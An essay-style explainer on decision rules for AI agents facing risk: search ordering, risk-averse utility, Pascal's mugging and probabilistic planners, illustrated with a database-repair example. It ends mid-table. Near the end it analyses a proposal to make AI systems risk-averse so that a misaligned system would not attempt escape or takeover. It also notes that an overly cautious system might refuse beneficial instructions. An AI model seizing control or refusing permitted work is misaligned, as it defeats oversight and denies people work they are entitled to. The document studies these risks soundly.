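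Trying method *i* before method *j* has the lower expected cost when *p*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ is greater than *p*ⱼ/*c*ⱼ, where *p* is a method's chance of success and *c* is its cost, so the agent should start with the method that has the highest chance of success per unit of cost. Suppose one method works 30% of the time and costs 2 points, and another works 60% of the time and costs 10. Starting with the first costs 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 9 points on average, and starting with the second costs 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 10.8. The agent has a 72% chance of reaching its goal in either order.

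The same comparison can order a longer list. Swapping two neighbouring attempts that are in the wrong order lowers the total expected loss, so in the best order each attempt's ratio is at least as high as the next one's. An attempt's ratio grows without limit as its expected loss approaches zero, so an attempt with no expected loss and any chance of success goes first. In the database example, trying the risk-free attempt first halves the expected loss from the riskier repair, from 50 points to 25.

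Kalagnanam and Henrion (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, compared this rule with the habits of motorcycle mechanics. For each of five symptoms, they asked two mechanics in what order they would check the parts that could be at fault, how long each check took, and how likely each part was to be the cause. For an engine that idled badly because of its carburettor, one mechanic's second check was a 30-minute inspection of a jet that he thought was to blame about one time in ten. He looked for an air leak only after that, although that check took 15 minutes and he thought a leak was to blame more than half the time. His order would take 50 minutes on average to find the fault, and the rule's order would take 32.

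Over all the symptoms and both mechanics, the rule cut the expected time by an average of 14%. Kalagnanam and Henrion calculated this saving from the mechanics' own estimates, so it shows that the mechanics' orders were slower than the rule's by those estimates, but not how much time the rule would save in a real garage. One mechanic accepted the new order, but the other preferred to follow the chain of causes through the engine. Kalagnanam and Henrion also admit that mechanics who charge for their time may not be trying to minimize it.

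### Weitzman's search rule

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman solved a more general version of the problem, in which successes can differ in value. Pandora faces several closed boxes, each containing a prize of unknown value, and must pay a fee to open each one. She knows the fees and the probabilities of the prizes, opens one box at a time, and can stop whenever she likes and keep the best prize she has found.

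Weitzman gives each box a number called its reservation price. Imagine that Pandora already holds a prize worth *z*. Opening another box helps her only if it contains something better, so it is worth the fee only if the expected improvement is at least as large as the fee. The reservation price is the value of *z* at which the two are equal:

*c* = expected value of max(*x* − *z*, 0)

Here *x* is the prize in the box. Pandora should keep opening the closed box with the highest reservation price until she holds a prize worth more than the reservation price of every box still closed. She can calculate each box's reservation price without considering the other boxes.

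For a box that contains either a prize R, with probability *p*, or nothing, the reservation price is

*z* = R − *c*/*p*

If every box offers the same prize, this gives the order derived above, with the highest chance of success per unit of cost first. A free box has a reservation price of R. For the database, we can treat A's expected loss of 50 points as its fee. A's reservation price is then 100 − 50/0.9, or about 44, and B's is 100. The agent should try the copy first, stop if it works, and otherwise repair in place, since 44 is more than the zero it gets from doing nothing.

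If the prizes differ, ranking attempts by chance of success per point of fee is no longer reliable. An attempt with a 50% chance of 30 points for a fee of 5 has a higher ratio than one with a 50% chance of 100 points for a fee of 20. But its reservation price is only 20, compared with 60 for the other, so the 100-point attempt should go first. That order has an expected value of 35 points, compared with 32.5 for the reverse.

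The best action to try first may even be one that the agent would reject if it had only one attempt. Weitzman gives the example of an organization that could develop two technologies, alpha and omega, but will use at most one. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and would save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. With interest at 10% per period, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and developing omega alone is worth 19.7. But if the organization can develop one and then decide whether to develop the other, it should start with omega, which is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. The organization can still turn to alpha if omega fails, but if it starts with alpha and saves 100, omega is no longer worth the expense.

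The difference is tiny in this case, but the principle is general. Weitzman says that searchers should look early at options with a low probability of a high payoff, because how bad a box's worst prizes are has no effect on when to open it. That is true only because Pandora never has to keep a bad prize. The agent cannot hand back a wrecked database, so harm that it cannot undo has to be included in the fee. If we instead treated the loss of the records as a prize worth −500 in a box with no fee, A's reservation price would be 100, the same as B's, because the formula counts only prizes better than *z*.

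A variant of the problem covers failures that end the search. Weitzman describes a machine that can dig several gold mines in turn, but each mine has some chance of breaking it for good after the gold is dug out. The owner keeps all the gold, so only the order matters. The owner should start with the mine that has the most gold per unit of breakdown probability. Suppose one mine holds 10 units with a 1% chance of breakdown, and another holds 100 units with a 20% chance. Starting with the small mine yields 10 + 0.99 × 100 = 109 units on average, and starting with the large one yields 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 108. A mine that cannot break the machine should come before all the others, however little gold it holds.

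### Delay and deadlines

These results assume that the agent can take as long as it likes, or at least that it knows how much value waiting loses. If the copy takes several hours, everybody who needs the database has to wait. Suppose this delay takes *d* points off the value of a working database, whichever method produces it. Trying the copy first is then worth 0.95 × (100 − *d*) − 25, while repairing in place straight away is still worth 40. The agent should skip the copy if *d* is more than about 32. The copy is still risk-free in the sense used here, since a late repair leaves everyone better off than no repair, but an agent that starts with it gives up the chance of an early repair.

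Deadlines cause more trouble than gradual delay because they can leave time for only one of two attempts. In an example from *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021), a tester has three tests for faults and two time slots, and can stop after the first slot if a test has found a fault. Suppose a cheap test costs 1 and finds a fault 99% of the time, a free test finds one 1% of the time, and an expensive test costs 100 and also finds one 1% of the time. If the free test runs alone in the first slot, the tester will almost certainly have to pay for both of the others, at an expected cost of 99.99. Running the cheap test first and the other two together afterwards has an expected cost of only 2, and running the free test alongside the cheap one in the first slot lowers this to 1.99. Running the free test early therefore does no harm unless it uses up time that a better test needs.

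Weitzman's rule can fail just as badly. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two boxes, one of which Pandora can open only in the first round. With a suitable choice of numbers, that box has a fee of 0.99 and a 1% chance of holding 100, and otherwise holds 1. The other box, which she can open later, also has a 1% chance of holding 100 but is otherwise empty, and its fee is very slightly lower. Its reservation price is higher (1.01 versus 1), so Pandora opens it first under Weitzman's rule and loses the chance to open the urgent box. Her expected gain is about 0.01, but it would have been 1 if she had opened the urgent box first.

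Qin and colleagues offer a fairly simple strategy that is guaranteed at least half of the best possible expected value under deadlines. For the general case, where fees and prizes can also change over time, *Pandora's Box Problem With Time Constraints* (2024) describes an efficient method, but it is guaranteed only to come within a factor of 21.3 of the best strategy. Both guarantees describe the worst case. A small problem like the database repair needs no special rule, since the agent can list the possible plans and work out the value of each.

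### When one attempt affects the next

The 70 points for trying both repairs depended on the assumption that a failed repair on the copy doesn't change A's chances. That is doubtful, because whatever ruined the first repair may ruin the second. Suppose half of all damaged databases have light damage and half have heavy damage. Both repairs always work on light damage, but on heavy damage, repairing a copy never works and repairing in place (A) works 80% of the time. The overall success rates are still 50% and 90%, but if the repair on the copy fails, the agent knows that the damage is heavy. A's chance of success is then 80%, below the threshold of 83%, and its expected value is −20.

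The agent should therefore try the copy first and stop if it fails, a plan worth 50 points. If it went ahead with A after the copy failed, the plan would be worth only 40, no better than repairing in place from the start. Starting with the copy is right partly because its failure is evidence against going ahead with A. Weitzman thinks it plausible that, other things being equal, an attempt that reveals more about the others should go earlier, but he sees no simple rule for this except in very elementary cases.

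An attempt can also make later ones cheaper. A mechanic who has taken the cover off a machine can check everything underneath without taking it off again. *The Cost of Troubleshooting Cost Clusters with Inside Information* (2012) deals with repairs that share an opening cost. Once the mechanic has decided when to open each group, the repairs between one opening and the next should still be ordered by chance of success per unit of cost. But while the cover is still on, the cost of removing it counts against the first repair underneath. A repair with a 20% chance of working and a cost of 1 has a ratio of 0.2, but only 0.02 if removing the cover first costs 9.

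Other attempts can prevent later ones. If Pat asks Chris for money and he takes offence, she may not be able to ask him for a lift to the racetrack. A failed repair of the copy might fill the disk and leave no room for the temporary files that the second repair needs. The agent should count the value of any option it loses this way against the first attempt, which may mean that the attempt was not risk-free.

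Weitzman lists many more features that his model leaves out, including running several searches at once and abandoning a project halfway. He warns that the rule depends more on its simplifying assumptions than it might seem, but he thinks any good search should still include something like it.

### When to take the risk

If the agent can make only one attempt, a risk-free action can be too unlikely to work. By expected value, a copy with a 30% chance of success is worth 30 points, so the agent would do better to repair in place, which is worth 40. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcome might still choose the copy.

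A risk-free action can also achieve too little when it succeeds. The agent's copy lacks some of what the live system has, and we have assumed that this affects only the chance of repairing it. If the repaired copy also lacked the last month's records, it might be worth only 70 points. B would then be worth 0.5 × 70 = 35, less than A's 40. Since B works only half the time, the repaired copy has to be worth more than 80 points for a single attempt at B to beat A.

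Always choosing the risk-free action gives up more expected value as the stakes grow. If a working database is worth 1,000 points, an agent that has one attempt and insists on a copy gives up 350 points of expected value. This might be justified if the agent doubted its 90% estimate, but not if the estimate is right.

Refusing every action that carries a risk doesn't work either. An agent that had no way to copy the database would have to leave it alone, even though repairing it in place is worth 40 points more. The null action is risk-free by definition, so the agent could always follow this rule by doing nothing.

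## Should risk count for more than its expected cost?

Suppose that a failed repair in place (A) loses 300 points instead of 500, perhaps because another office holds some of the records. A's expected value is now 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60, while repairing a copy (B) is still worth 50. An agent that has one attempt and maximizes expected value will overwrite the original. But A has a 10% chance of destroying the surviving records and B has none, so a cautious owner might still want the agent to use the copy. The expected value calculation already deducts 30 points from A for that chance, but several well-known decision rules deduct more.

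### Rules that penalize risk

Economists usually explain caution by the shape of the utility curve. If the points stand for money, each extra point may matter less than the one before, and each further point lost may hurt more. A curve with this shape is concave. One common version has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which means that the agent's choices between gambles don't depend on how much it already has:

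u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx)

The larger α is, the more the agent dislikes risk. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the agent would value as highly as the gamble. With α = 0.001, the certainty equivalent is 52 points for A and 49 for B, so the agent still prefers A. With α = 0.002, the certainty equivalents are 42 and 47.5, so it prefers B. The preference changes at about α = 0.0014. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) uses α = 0.01 in its examples with dollars. At that value, attempting A is as bad as a sure loss of 85 points, so the agent would rather leave the database alone than attempt A.

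This reasoning applies only if the points measure something other than utility. If 100 and −300 already express how good or bad each outcome is for the owner, applying a concave curve to them counts the badness of a large loss twice. An agent with a concave curve still maximizes an expected value, but it assigns the loss a different value.

A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad outcome and lets the agent choose freely among the actions that stay within the limit. If the limit is a 5% chance of any loss, it excludes A and the agent picks B. This limit is easy to state and check, but it ignores the size of the loss. It would still exclude A if failure lost only a single point, and it would allow an action with a 4% chance of losing a million points.

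It also matters whether the agent applies the limit once to the whole plan or again at each step. Suppose it has time to try the copy first and repair in place if that fails, and the two repairs fail independently. The whole plan is worth 80 points and has a 5% chance of losing the records, which is just within the limit. But once the copy has failed, repairing in place has a 10% chance of losing them. An agent that applies the limit again at each step will stop there, without finishing the plan it approved.

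Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does take the size of losses into account, because it averages the worst outcomes up to a chosen share of the probability. Over the worst 10%, A averages −300 and B averages 0. Over the worst 20%, half of A's outcomes are failures and half are successes, so A averages −100. B stays ahead until the share reaches 40%, where A also averages 0. At 100%, CVaR equals expected value.

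CVaR ignores outcomes above the cut-off. For any share up to 50%, B averages zero, the same as leaving the database alone, so the agent would have no reason to attempt even a repair with no downside. It would need expected value at least as a tie-breaker. The right share also depends on the task. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) compares a language model that can be set to different CVaR levels with methods that train a separate model for each level, on tasks that include completing film reviews positively and avoiding harmful replies.

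The philosopher Lara Buchak changes the weights on the probabilities instead of the values. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that a rational agent may care about how good and bad outcomes are spread across a gamble, as well as about their average. For a gamble with two outcomes, her risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where *p* is the chance of the better outcome and *r* expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is expected value. If r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst. A then scores −300 + 0.81 × 400 = 24, and B scores 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25, so B is slightly better. With this choice of *r*, a gamble's score equals the average result if one played it twice and had to keep the worse result. Two attempts at A both succeed 81% of the time, and otherwise the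 agent has to keep a loss of 300.

Buchak's theory permits this attitude, but as Yeo notes in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, it also permits a rational agent to be neutral about risk. The theory therefore doesn't settle which attitude an agent should take when, like the database agent, it is risking other people's property. Yeo mentions Buchak's argument that we should err on the side of caution when we don't know what risks the people affected would accept. Another argument for caution is that we have a duty to guard against the worst outcome. But solidarity might require us to give everyone a chance of rescue, even if that makes the result less certain.

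Yeo asked people recruited online about a ship's captain who could either save 45 of 50 stranded people for sure, or take a gamble with a 90% chance of saving all 50 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. Participants said whether the captain was morally required to take the sure option, required to take the gamble, or free to do either. Requiring the sure option was the least popular answer, both here and in a similar case about poison gas. This is weak evidence against assuming that most people want an agent to avoid risk on their behalf, because about half of the 400 participants failed an attention check, which left only 201 usable answers.

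### When the probabilities are uncertain

The rules so far treat the 90% and the 50% as known. Suppose the agent can say only that A's chance of success is between 85% and 95%, and B's between 45% and 55%. A's expected value is then between 40 and 80, and B's between 45 and 55. One rule is to choose the action with the highest minimum expected value, which here is B, with 45 against A's 40. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed this rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989).

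The rule helps explain a pattern that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Many people would rather bet on a ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this. If they thought red was less than 50% likely in the second urn, they should prefer to bet on black from that urn. But if they allow for a range of mixtures, the worst case is below 50% for each colour.

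In the database example, the rule favours B because A's expected value is more sensitive to errors in the probability estimate. Success and failure are 400 points apart for A but only 100 apart for B, so each percentage point of possible error lowers A's lowest expected value by four points and B's by one. B ranks higher once the agent thinks both estimates could be off by more than about 3.3 percentage points in either direction.

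The result therefore depends heavily on how wide the agent makes its ranges, and the rule doesn't specify how to set them. If the agent allowed any probability from zero to one, B's lowest expected value would be zero and the agent would again have no reason to attempt a free repair. The rule also gives no weight to the chance that A is better than expected. A milder version ranks actions by a weighted average of their lowest and highest expected values. Then B ranks above A only if the lowest value gets more than five-sixths of the weight, which is quite pessimistic.

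### The case for expected value

An argument for maximizing an expectation starts from the independence axiom. It holds that if we prefer one gamble to another, mixing both with the same chance of the same third outcome shouldn't change our preference. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a technician has already repaired the database. If so, the result is worth 100 whatever the agent does. If not, the agent has to make the repair. With r(p) = p², Buchak's formula gives these scores:

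| Method | Before the toss | After the toss, if the agent must repair |
|---|---|---|
| A: repair in place | 61 | 24 |
| B: repair a copy | 56.25 | 25 |

Before the toss, the agent prefers A, which offers a 95% chance of 100 points and a 5% chance of losing 300. Once the agent learns that it has to make the repair, it prefers B, even though the possibility that the technician had done the work was the same for both methods.

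Someone could exploit this change. Suppose the agent is scheduled to use the copy. Before the toss, it would give up 1 point to switch to repairing in place. If it then had to make the repair, it would give up another half point to switch back. Whichever way the coin fell, it would lose at least 1 point and gain nothing. An expected-value maximizer could not lose points this way, because it ranks A first both before and after the toss.

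A defender of Buchak's theory can answer that a sensible agent would foresee the second switch and decline the first, or that it could make a plan and stick to it. Both approaches avoid the sure loss. But the agent that looks ahead has to settle for a plan it ranks lower, and before the toss it would give up as many as 4.75 points to have its later choice taken away. The agent that sticks to its plan repairs in place even though it now thinks the copy is better. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a person who makes one big decision, but they are awkward for an AI agent that revises its plans all day.

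The independence and sure-loss arguments are reasons to maximize expected utility, but they don't show that utility must be linear in points or dollars. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill point out in their Forethought paper that CARA agents, whose utility is concave, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a standard set of conditions for rational preference that includes independence. They therefore consider these agents immune to the usual schemes for extracting a sure loss.

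A separate argument is that A does better in the long run. Over a hundred independent databases, A earns an average total of 6,000 points and B earns 5,000, and A scores higher in about three batches out of four. Over a thousand databases, A scores higher about 99% of the time. An agent with r(p) = p² would choose B for any single database, but it would prefer A for the hundred taken together, valuing A at roughly 5,300 and B at roughly 4,700. If it knows that more databases are coming, then by choosing B each time it follows a plan that it ranks below choosing A each time.

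This argument has limits. Failures may not be independent, since a single bug could ruin every repair. A loss may also end the series, as it would if the company closed after losing its records. And the argument doesn't change what a CARA agent chooses, because such an agent prefers a set of independent gambles only if it prefers each gamble on its own. With α = 0.002, the agent would choose B for all thousand databases, even though A would almost certainly do better overall. Forethought counts this stability as an advantage because the agent will not reason its way out of risk aversion, but for the owner of a thousand databases it would be a serious fault.

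Many copies of an AI system can make similar choices for different people at the same time, so their results average out as they would over a long run of choices. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whether designers should frame each choice as a single user would or consider the expected total effect of all the agents of that type. The answer depends on whom the agent is acting for. A company that runs the database agent for ten thousand customers may be content with A's better average, but a customer who loses their only database doesn't get it back through other customers' gains.

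### Risk aversion that favours doing nothing

When we use a risk-averse rule, we have to decide whether to apply it to the outcomes or to the difference the agent makes to them. The two are the same in the database example, because leaving the database alone is certain to be worth zero, but they differ when the result of doing nothing is uncertain.

Suppose one of two backup disks is corrupt, and nobody knows which. The system will restore from the first disk tonight unless the agent switches it to the second. Both options have a 50% chance of a good restore worth 100 points, so it shouldn't matter which one the agent takes. But compared with doing nothing, switching has an even chance of gaining or losing 100 points. If the agent applies r(p) = p² to these differences, switching scores −100 + 0.25 × 200 = −50, while doing nothing scores zero by definition. Switching would score above zero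 only if a good restore from the second disk were worth more than 300 points.

Most actions in an uncertain world could turn out better or worse than inaction. An agent that is risk-averse about the difference it makes will therefore tend to do nothing, or to keep its current plan if that is its default. One way to reduce this bias toward the default is to shrink large gains and large losses equally, so that a gain and a loss of the same size cancel out when they are equally likely. Another is to stop treating a single option as the baseline.

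Robert's expected comparative utility theory compares each option with the best alternative in each possible state. It is a rival to expected value theory, but not a form of risk aversion.

Robert (2025), in *The Principles of Rational Choice*, shows that his theory agrees with expected utility whenever there are only two options and finitely many states. With more options, it can favour extremes over a compromise with higher expected utility. In one example, Alice is going for a walk and thinks rain and sunshine equally likely. She can dress fully for rain, fully for sunshine, or choose something in between. In one version, taking an umbrella and wearing rain boots has an expected utility of 6.5, while every other option has 6. Under Robert's theory, she should dress fully for one kind of weather or the other. He admits that such verdicts may seem counterintuitive.

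Another of his examples is harder to accept. Option *a* is worth 1,000 in a state with a probability of 0.1% and 1 otherwise, while option *b* is worth 0 in the rare state and 2 otherwise. The theory ranks *a* above *b*, as does expected utility. Now add option *c*, which is worth 900 in the rare state and 0 otherwise. It is worse than *a* in both states, but adding it makes the theory rank *b* above *a*, much as the option of doing nothing reversed the ranking of the two repairs in the original example. A planner often generates poor candidates while it searches for good ones, and on this theory a candidate that it was bound to reject could change its final choice.

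### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Ranking actions by expected value can also seem too bold. Suppose a stranger offers the database agent a tool in exchange for 50 points and says it will recover every file anyone has ever lost, a result worth a billion points. The agent thinks there is one chance in a million that this is true. The expected value of accepting is 1,000 − 50 = 950 points, far more than for either repair. If the agent becomes more doubtful, the stranger can offset the lower probability by promising a larger result.

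Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote it as a dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return a larger sum the next day. Each time Pascal objects that this is unlikely, the mugger raises the sum, until Pascal hands over the wallet.

Some of the risk-averse rules help the agent refuse the offer. A 5% limit on the chance of a loss excludes it, because the agent will almost certainly lose its 50 points. Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² gives the one-in-a-million chance a weight of only one in a trillion, so a promise of a billion points is no longer enough. But the stranger can still succeed by promising a quadrillion.

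A ceiling on utility limits how much an unlikely outcome can count, however large the promised reward. If no outcome can be worth more than 10,000 points, a one-in-a-million chance of anything is worth at most a hundredth of a point. The drawback is that an agent close to the ceiling hardly cares about further improvements, however large. A ceiling also doesn't protect against threats unless there is a floor as well. The CARA curve has no floor, so with α = 0.01 an agent would give up 50 points to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing 2,000, although the expected loss is only 0.002 points.

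Another proposal is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero, which the philosopher Bradley Monton defends in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Any exact threshold seems arbitrary, and the result depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. Suppose a repair could destroy the records through any of 2,000 different faults, each with a chance of one in two million. With a threshold of one in a million, an agent that considered each fault separately would ignore them all, although together they pose a one-in-a-thousand risk. Small risks also add up over time. If an agent ignores a one-in-a-million chance of disaster on each of a million independent occasions, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

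A third remedy still ranks actions by expected value, but the agent believes the stranger less as he promises more. If the probability falls faster than the promised value rises, larger promises have lower expected value. We treat most boasts this way, and it seems the best answer to strangers with fantastic offers. As a strict rule, though, it would stop an agent from believing that it could affect a vast number of people, even when it had excellent evidence.

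### Should AI systems be made risk-averse?

Forethought argues that AI companies should consider training their systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, as protection in case a system turns out to have goals its developers didn't intend. Suppose such a system thinks it has a 50% chance of escaping human control and taking over the universe. If it is risk-neutral, it would cooperate only if offered more than half the universe. If it has a CARA utility curve with α = 0.01, it would prefer a 51% chance of being paid $394 to attempting a takeover, because its utility has a ceiling that makes the universe worth hardly more to it than a few hundred dollars.

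A system can also be too risk-averse for this purpose. It might prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394. A system that was equally risk-averse about human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because following it would slightly raise the risk of a catastrophe. Forethought advises companies not to combine constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with a goal of unconstrained welfare maximization.

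The proposal concerns the system's own resources, so it doesn't imply that the database agent should choose B. Forethought compares such systems to hedge fund traders, who are cautious with their own money but whose employers use bonuses to get them to take more risk with the fund's money. In principle, a risk-averse agent could be paid to treat the owner's database exactly as the owner wants.

Experiments can test whether training produces this kind of caution. Developers can safely train a system only on small gambles, but the choice that matters would have enormous stakes. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, built a benchmark to measure how far the caution carries over. According to Forethought, it carried over substantially but imperfectly with several training methods.

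Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried a different method on four open models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character, gave it to one copy of each model, and trained another copy to respond the same way without the description. They then tested the models on choices between gambles, a format they had excluded from training. In one test item, the model has $70,000 and two options. The first has an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything. The second has a 78% chance of winning $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything. The target answer is the first option, although its expected value is $664,520 lower, and its chance of ruin is eight percentage points lower.

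The training made the models substantially more risk-averse, though the two Gemma models learned it more easily than the two Qwen models. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the form of the questions, their best versions of the Qwen models chose the target action 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on the benchmark. For the Gemma models, the directly trained versions did as well or better. General knowledge scores hardly changed, but all four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards.

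The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. The Gemma models' caution also spread strongly to choices about computing time and more weakly to choices about saving lives and another person's money. A database agent trained this way might therefore choose the copy even if its owner had told it to maximize expected value.

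## How do AI planners combine the chance of success with value?

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions and needs a way to score the candidates it finds. Many planners start from a goal, which a plan either reaches or misses. Wellman and Doyle argue in *Preferential Semantics for Goals* that such goals are not enough for choosing an action. The goal of a working database, for instance, doesn't specify how bad it would be to destroy the records. Researchers have since added probabilities, costs and penalties in several ways, but most of the resulting planners would still repair the database in place (A) rather than on a copy (B).

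### Accepting any plan that is likely enough

C-BURIDAN, a planner from the 1990s, accepts any plan whose chance of success reaches a threshold. Draper, Hanks and Weld (2013) illustrate it in *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gathering* with a robot that has to paint a widget, ship it if it is sound or reject it if it is flawed, and notify a supervisor. The widget has a 30% chance of being flawed, and a flawed widget starts with a visible blemish. A sensor misses the blemish 10% of the time but never reports one that isn't there. Painting works 95% of the time, and it removes the blemish but not the flaw.

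The planner starts with an empty plan, then adds steps and recalculates the chance of success until it reaches the threshold of 80%. If the robot only paints and ships the widget, it succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.95 = 66.5%, and extra coats of paint cannot raise this above 70%. So the planner adds an inspection before the painting, and has the robot ship the widget if the sensor reports no blemish and reject it otherwise. The sensor misses a flaw in 3% of all cases, so the new plan succeeds with probability 0.97 × 0.95 = 92.15%, and the planner stops.

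Draper and colleagues reasonably do not ask for the plan most likely to succeed. When a step can fail at random, there may be no such plan, because repeating the step always raises the chance of success a little. They admit that C-BURIDAN does not account for the resources a plan uses.

It also treats all failures alike. A second coat of paint would raise the chance of success to 96.8%, while a second inspection would raise it to only 94.7%. But suppose the firm loses 1 point for an unpainted widget and 100 for shipping a flawed one. The second inspection then cuts the expected loss from 3.05 points to 0.35, while the second coat hardly changes it.

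In the database example, an 80% threshold rules out B. If there is time to try the copy first and then repair in place, that plan meets the threshold, but so does repairing in place immediately. A planner that finds the one-step plan first will stop there and lose 30 points of expected value.

### Maximizing the chance of reaching the goal

Other planners ignore costs and look for the plan most likely to reach the goal. Researchers call this problem MAXPROB. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, write the best achievable chance from a state *s* as

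P\*(s) = the highest value, over the available actions *a*, of Σ T(s, a, s′) P\*(s′)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*, and P\* is 1 at the goal. This is Lawford-Smith's scalar feasibility applied to whole plans.

With time for only one attempt, a MAXPROB planner chooses A. With time for both repairs, it tries the copy first, which is also the best plan by expected value if the two repairs fail independently. But if failure on the copy shows that the damage is heavy, repairing in place is worth −20 points. The MAXPROB planner still does it, because stopping would leave no chance of a working database.

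*GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) uses a river to show what happens when a planner ignores cost. A person can walk up to 9,999 metres along the bank and swim across, or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge. The current may carry a swimmer towards a waterfall, so starting further upstream is safer. A MAXPROB planner always walks to the bridge, even if it could swim from a much nearer point with almost no risk.

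### Dead ends

Stochastic shortest-path planners take cost into account by minimizing the expected cost of reaching the goal. If C(s, a) is the cost of an action, the lowest expected cost from a state satisfies

J(s) = the lowest value, over the available actions *a*, of C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J(s′)

This works when some plan is certain to reach the goal, but not when there are dead ends, which are states from which no plan can reach it. The expected cost from a dead end is infinite because the agent keeps incurring costs forever. Any plan that might lead to a dead end therefore also has an infinite expected cost, whether the chance of that is one in a million or 99%.

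If the agent can avoid every dead end from where it starts, the planner can still find a plan with a finite cost. When every plan risks reaching a dead end, Kolobov and colleagues propose two solutions.

One method is to rank plans lexicographically: the planner first maximizes the chance of reaching the goal, and compares expected costs only if two plans tie. It counts only the costs of runs that reach the goal. Kolobov and colleagues recommend this method for an ascent of Everest, where the climbers would place infinite value on their own lives. They equate maximizing the chance of reaching the summit with minimizing the chance of a fatal accident.

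But these are different aims if the climbers can turn back. Suppose a storm arrives during their only attempt, and going on means a 60% chance of reaching the summit and a 40% chance of death. The lexicographic planner goes on, because turning back gives up the summit. Climbers who consider death infinitely bad would turn back. The rule does not distinguish a harmless failure, such as turning back, from a fatal one.

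The other repair is to assign a finite penalty, D, to reaching a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues describe someone who remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A private jet would almost certainly get her there in time, while a cheap flight with a connection might not. A lexicographic planner would hire the jet, but if missing the concert would cost her only the price of the ticket, she should take the cheap flight.

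A simple penalty for dead ends can make an agent that still has a chance of reaching the goal look worse off than one already in a dead end. Suppose the penalty, D, is 100, and the agent's only action costs 10.1 and has a 10% chance of reaching the goal and a 90% chance of leading to a dead end. The expected cost is 10.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 100.1, which is more than D. To prevent this, Kolobov and colleagues let the agent give up and take the penalty D whenever the expected cost of continuing is at least D.

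Giving up therefore has the same cost as reaching a dead end. In the database example, leaving the files alone and destroying them would both cost D, so A would have an expected cost of 0.1D and B of 0.5D. The planner would choose A whatever the size of D. A designer can correct this by adding a separate penalty for the harm. If D is 100 and A has an added penalty of 50 for its expected harm, the expected costs are 60 for A, 50 for B and 100 for giving up. This is the same ranking as by expected value.

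A small penalty can also make very different plans score the same. With D at 4, a plan that costs 3 and always works ties with one that costs 1 and works half the time, since 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. Kolobov and colleagues object that the penalty takes the chance of success into account only indirectly. That seems to be a problem only if 4 understates how bad failure is.

For any given problem, a large enough penalty produces the same plans as the lexicographic rule. Kolobov and colleagues tested this on 21 problems from planning competitions. A penalty of 500 gave a plan that was optimal by both standards in every case, and the penalty version was at least ten times faster to solve. They know of no principled way to choose the penalty, but say it is usually easy to guess from the problem. Freire and Delgado prove that no single penalty is large enough for all problems.

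### Goal and cost in one utility function

Freire and Delgado propose a criterion called GUBS, for "Goals with Utility-Based Semantics". It gives each possible run of a plan a utility of

U = u(C) + K if the run reaches the goal, and u(C) if it doesn't

Here C is the total cost, *u* falls as the cost rises but stays between a minimum and a maximum, and K is a bonus for reaching the goal. The planner maximizes the expected value of U. If K is larger than the whole range of *u*, any run that reaches the goal is better than any run that doesn't, whatever their costs. Wellman and Doyle's condition is weaker because it only requires reaching the goal to be better when the costs are equal.

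Unlike the lexicographic rule, GUBS can rank a much cheaper plan above one that is slightly more likely to succeed. Freire and Delgado compare a plan that works 90% of the time and costs 1,000 with one that works 89% of the time and costs 1. The lexicographic rule chooses the expensive plan. GUBS can choose the cheap one, but if *u* has a range of 1 and the designer sets K above 89, it chooses the likelier plan whatever the costs.

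The criteria can rank the same actions very differently. Suppose an agent has to recover a deleted file from fragments on a disk. It knows four methods but can try only one, because each method uses up the fragments. If it fails, the file is lost, but there is no other harm.

| Method | Chance of success | Hours of work | Expected cost with a penalty of 10 | GUBS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 60% | 1 | 5 | 2.19 |
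| Standard | 85% | 5 | 6.5 | 2.65 |
| Thorough | 95% | 20 | 20.5 | 2.72 |
| Exhaustive | 96% | 100 | 100.4 | 2.29 |

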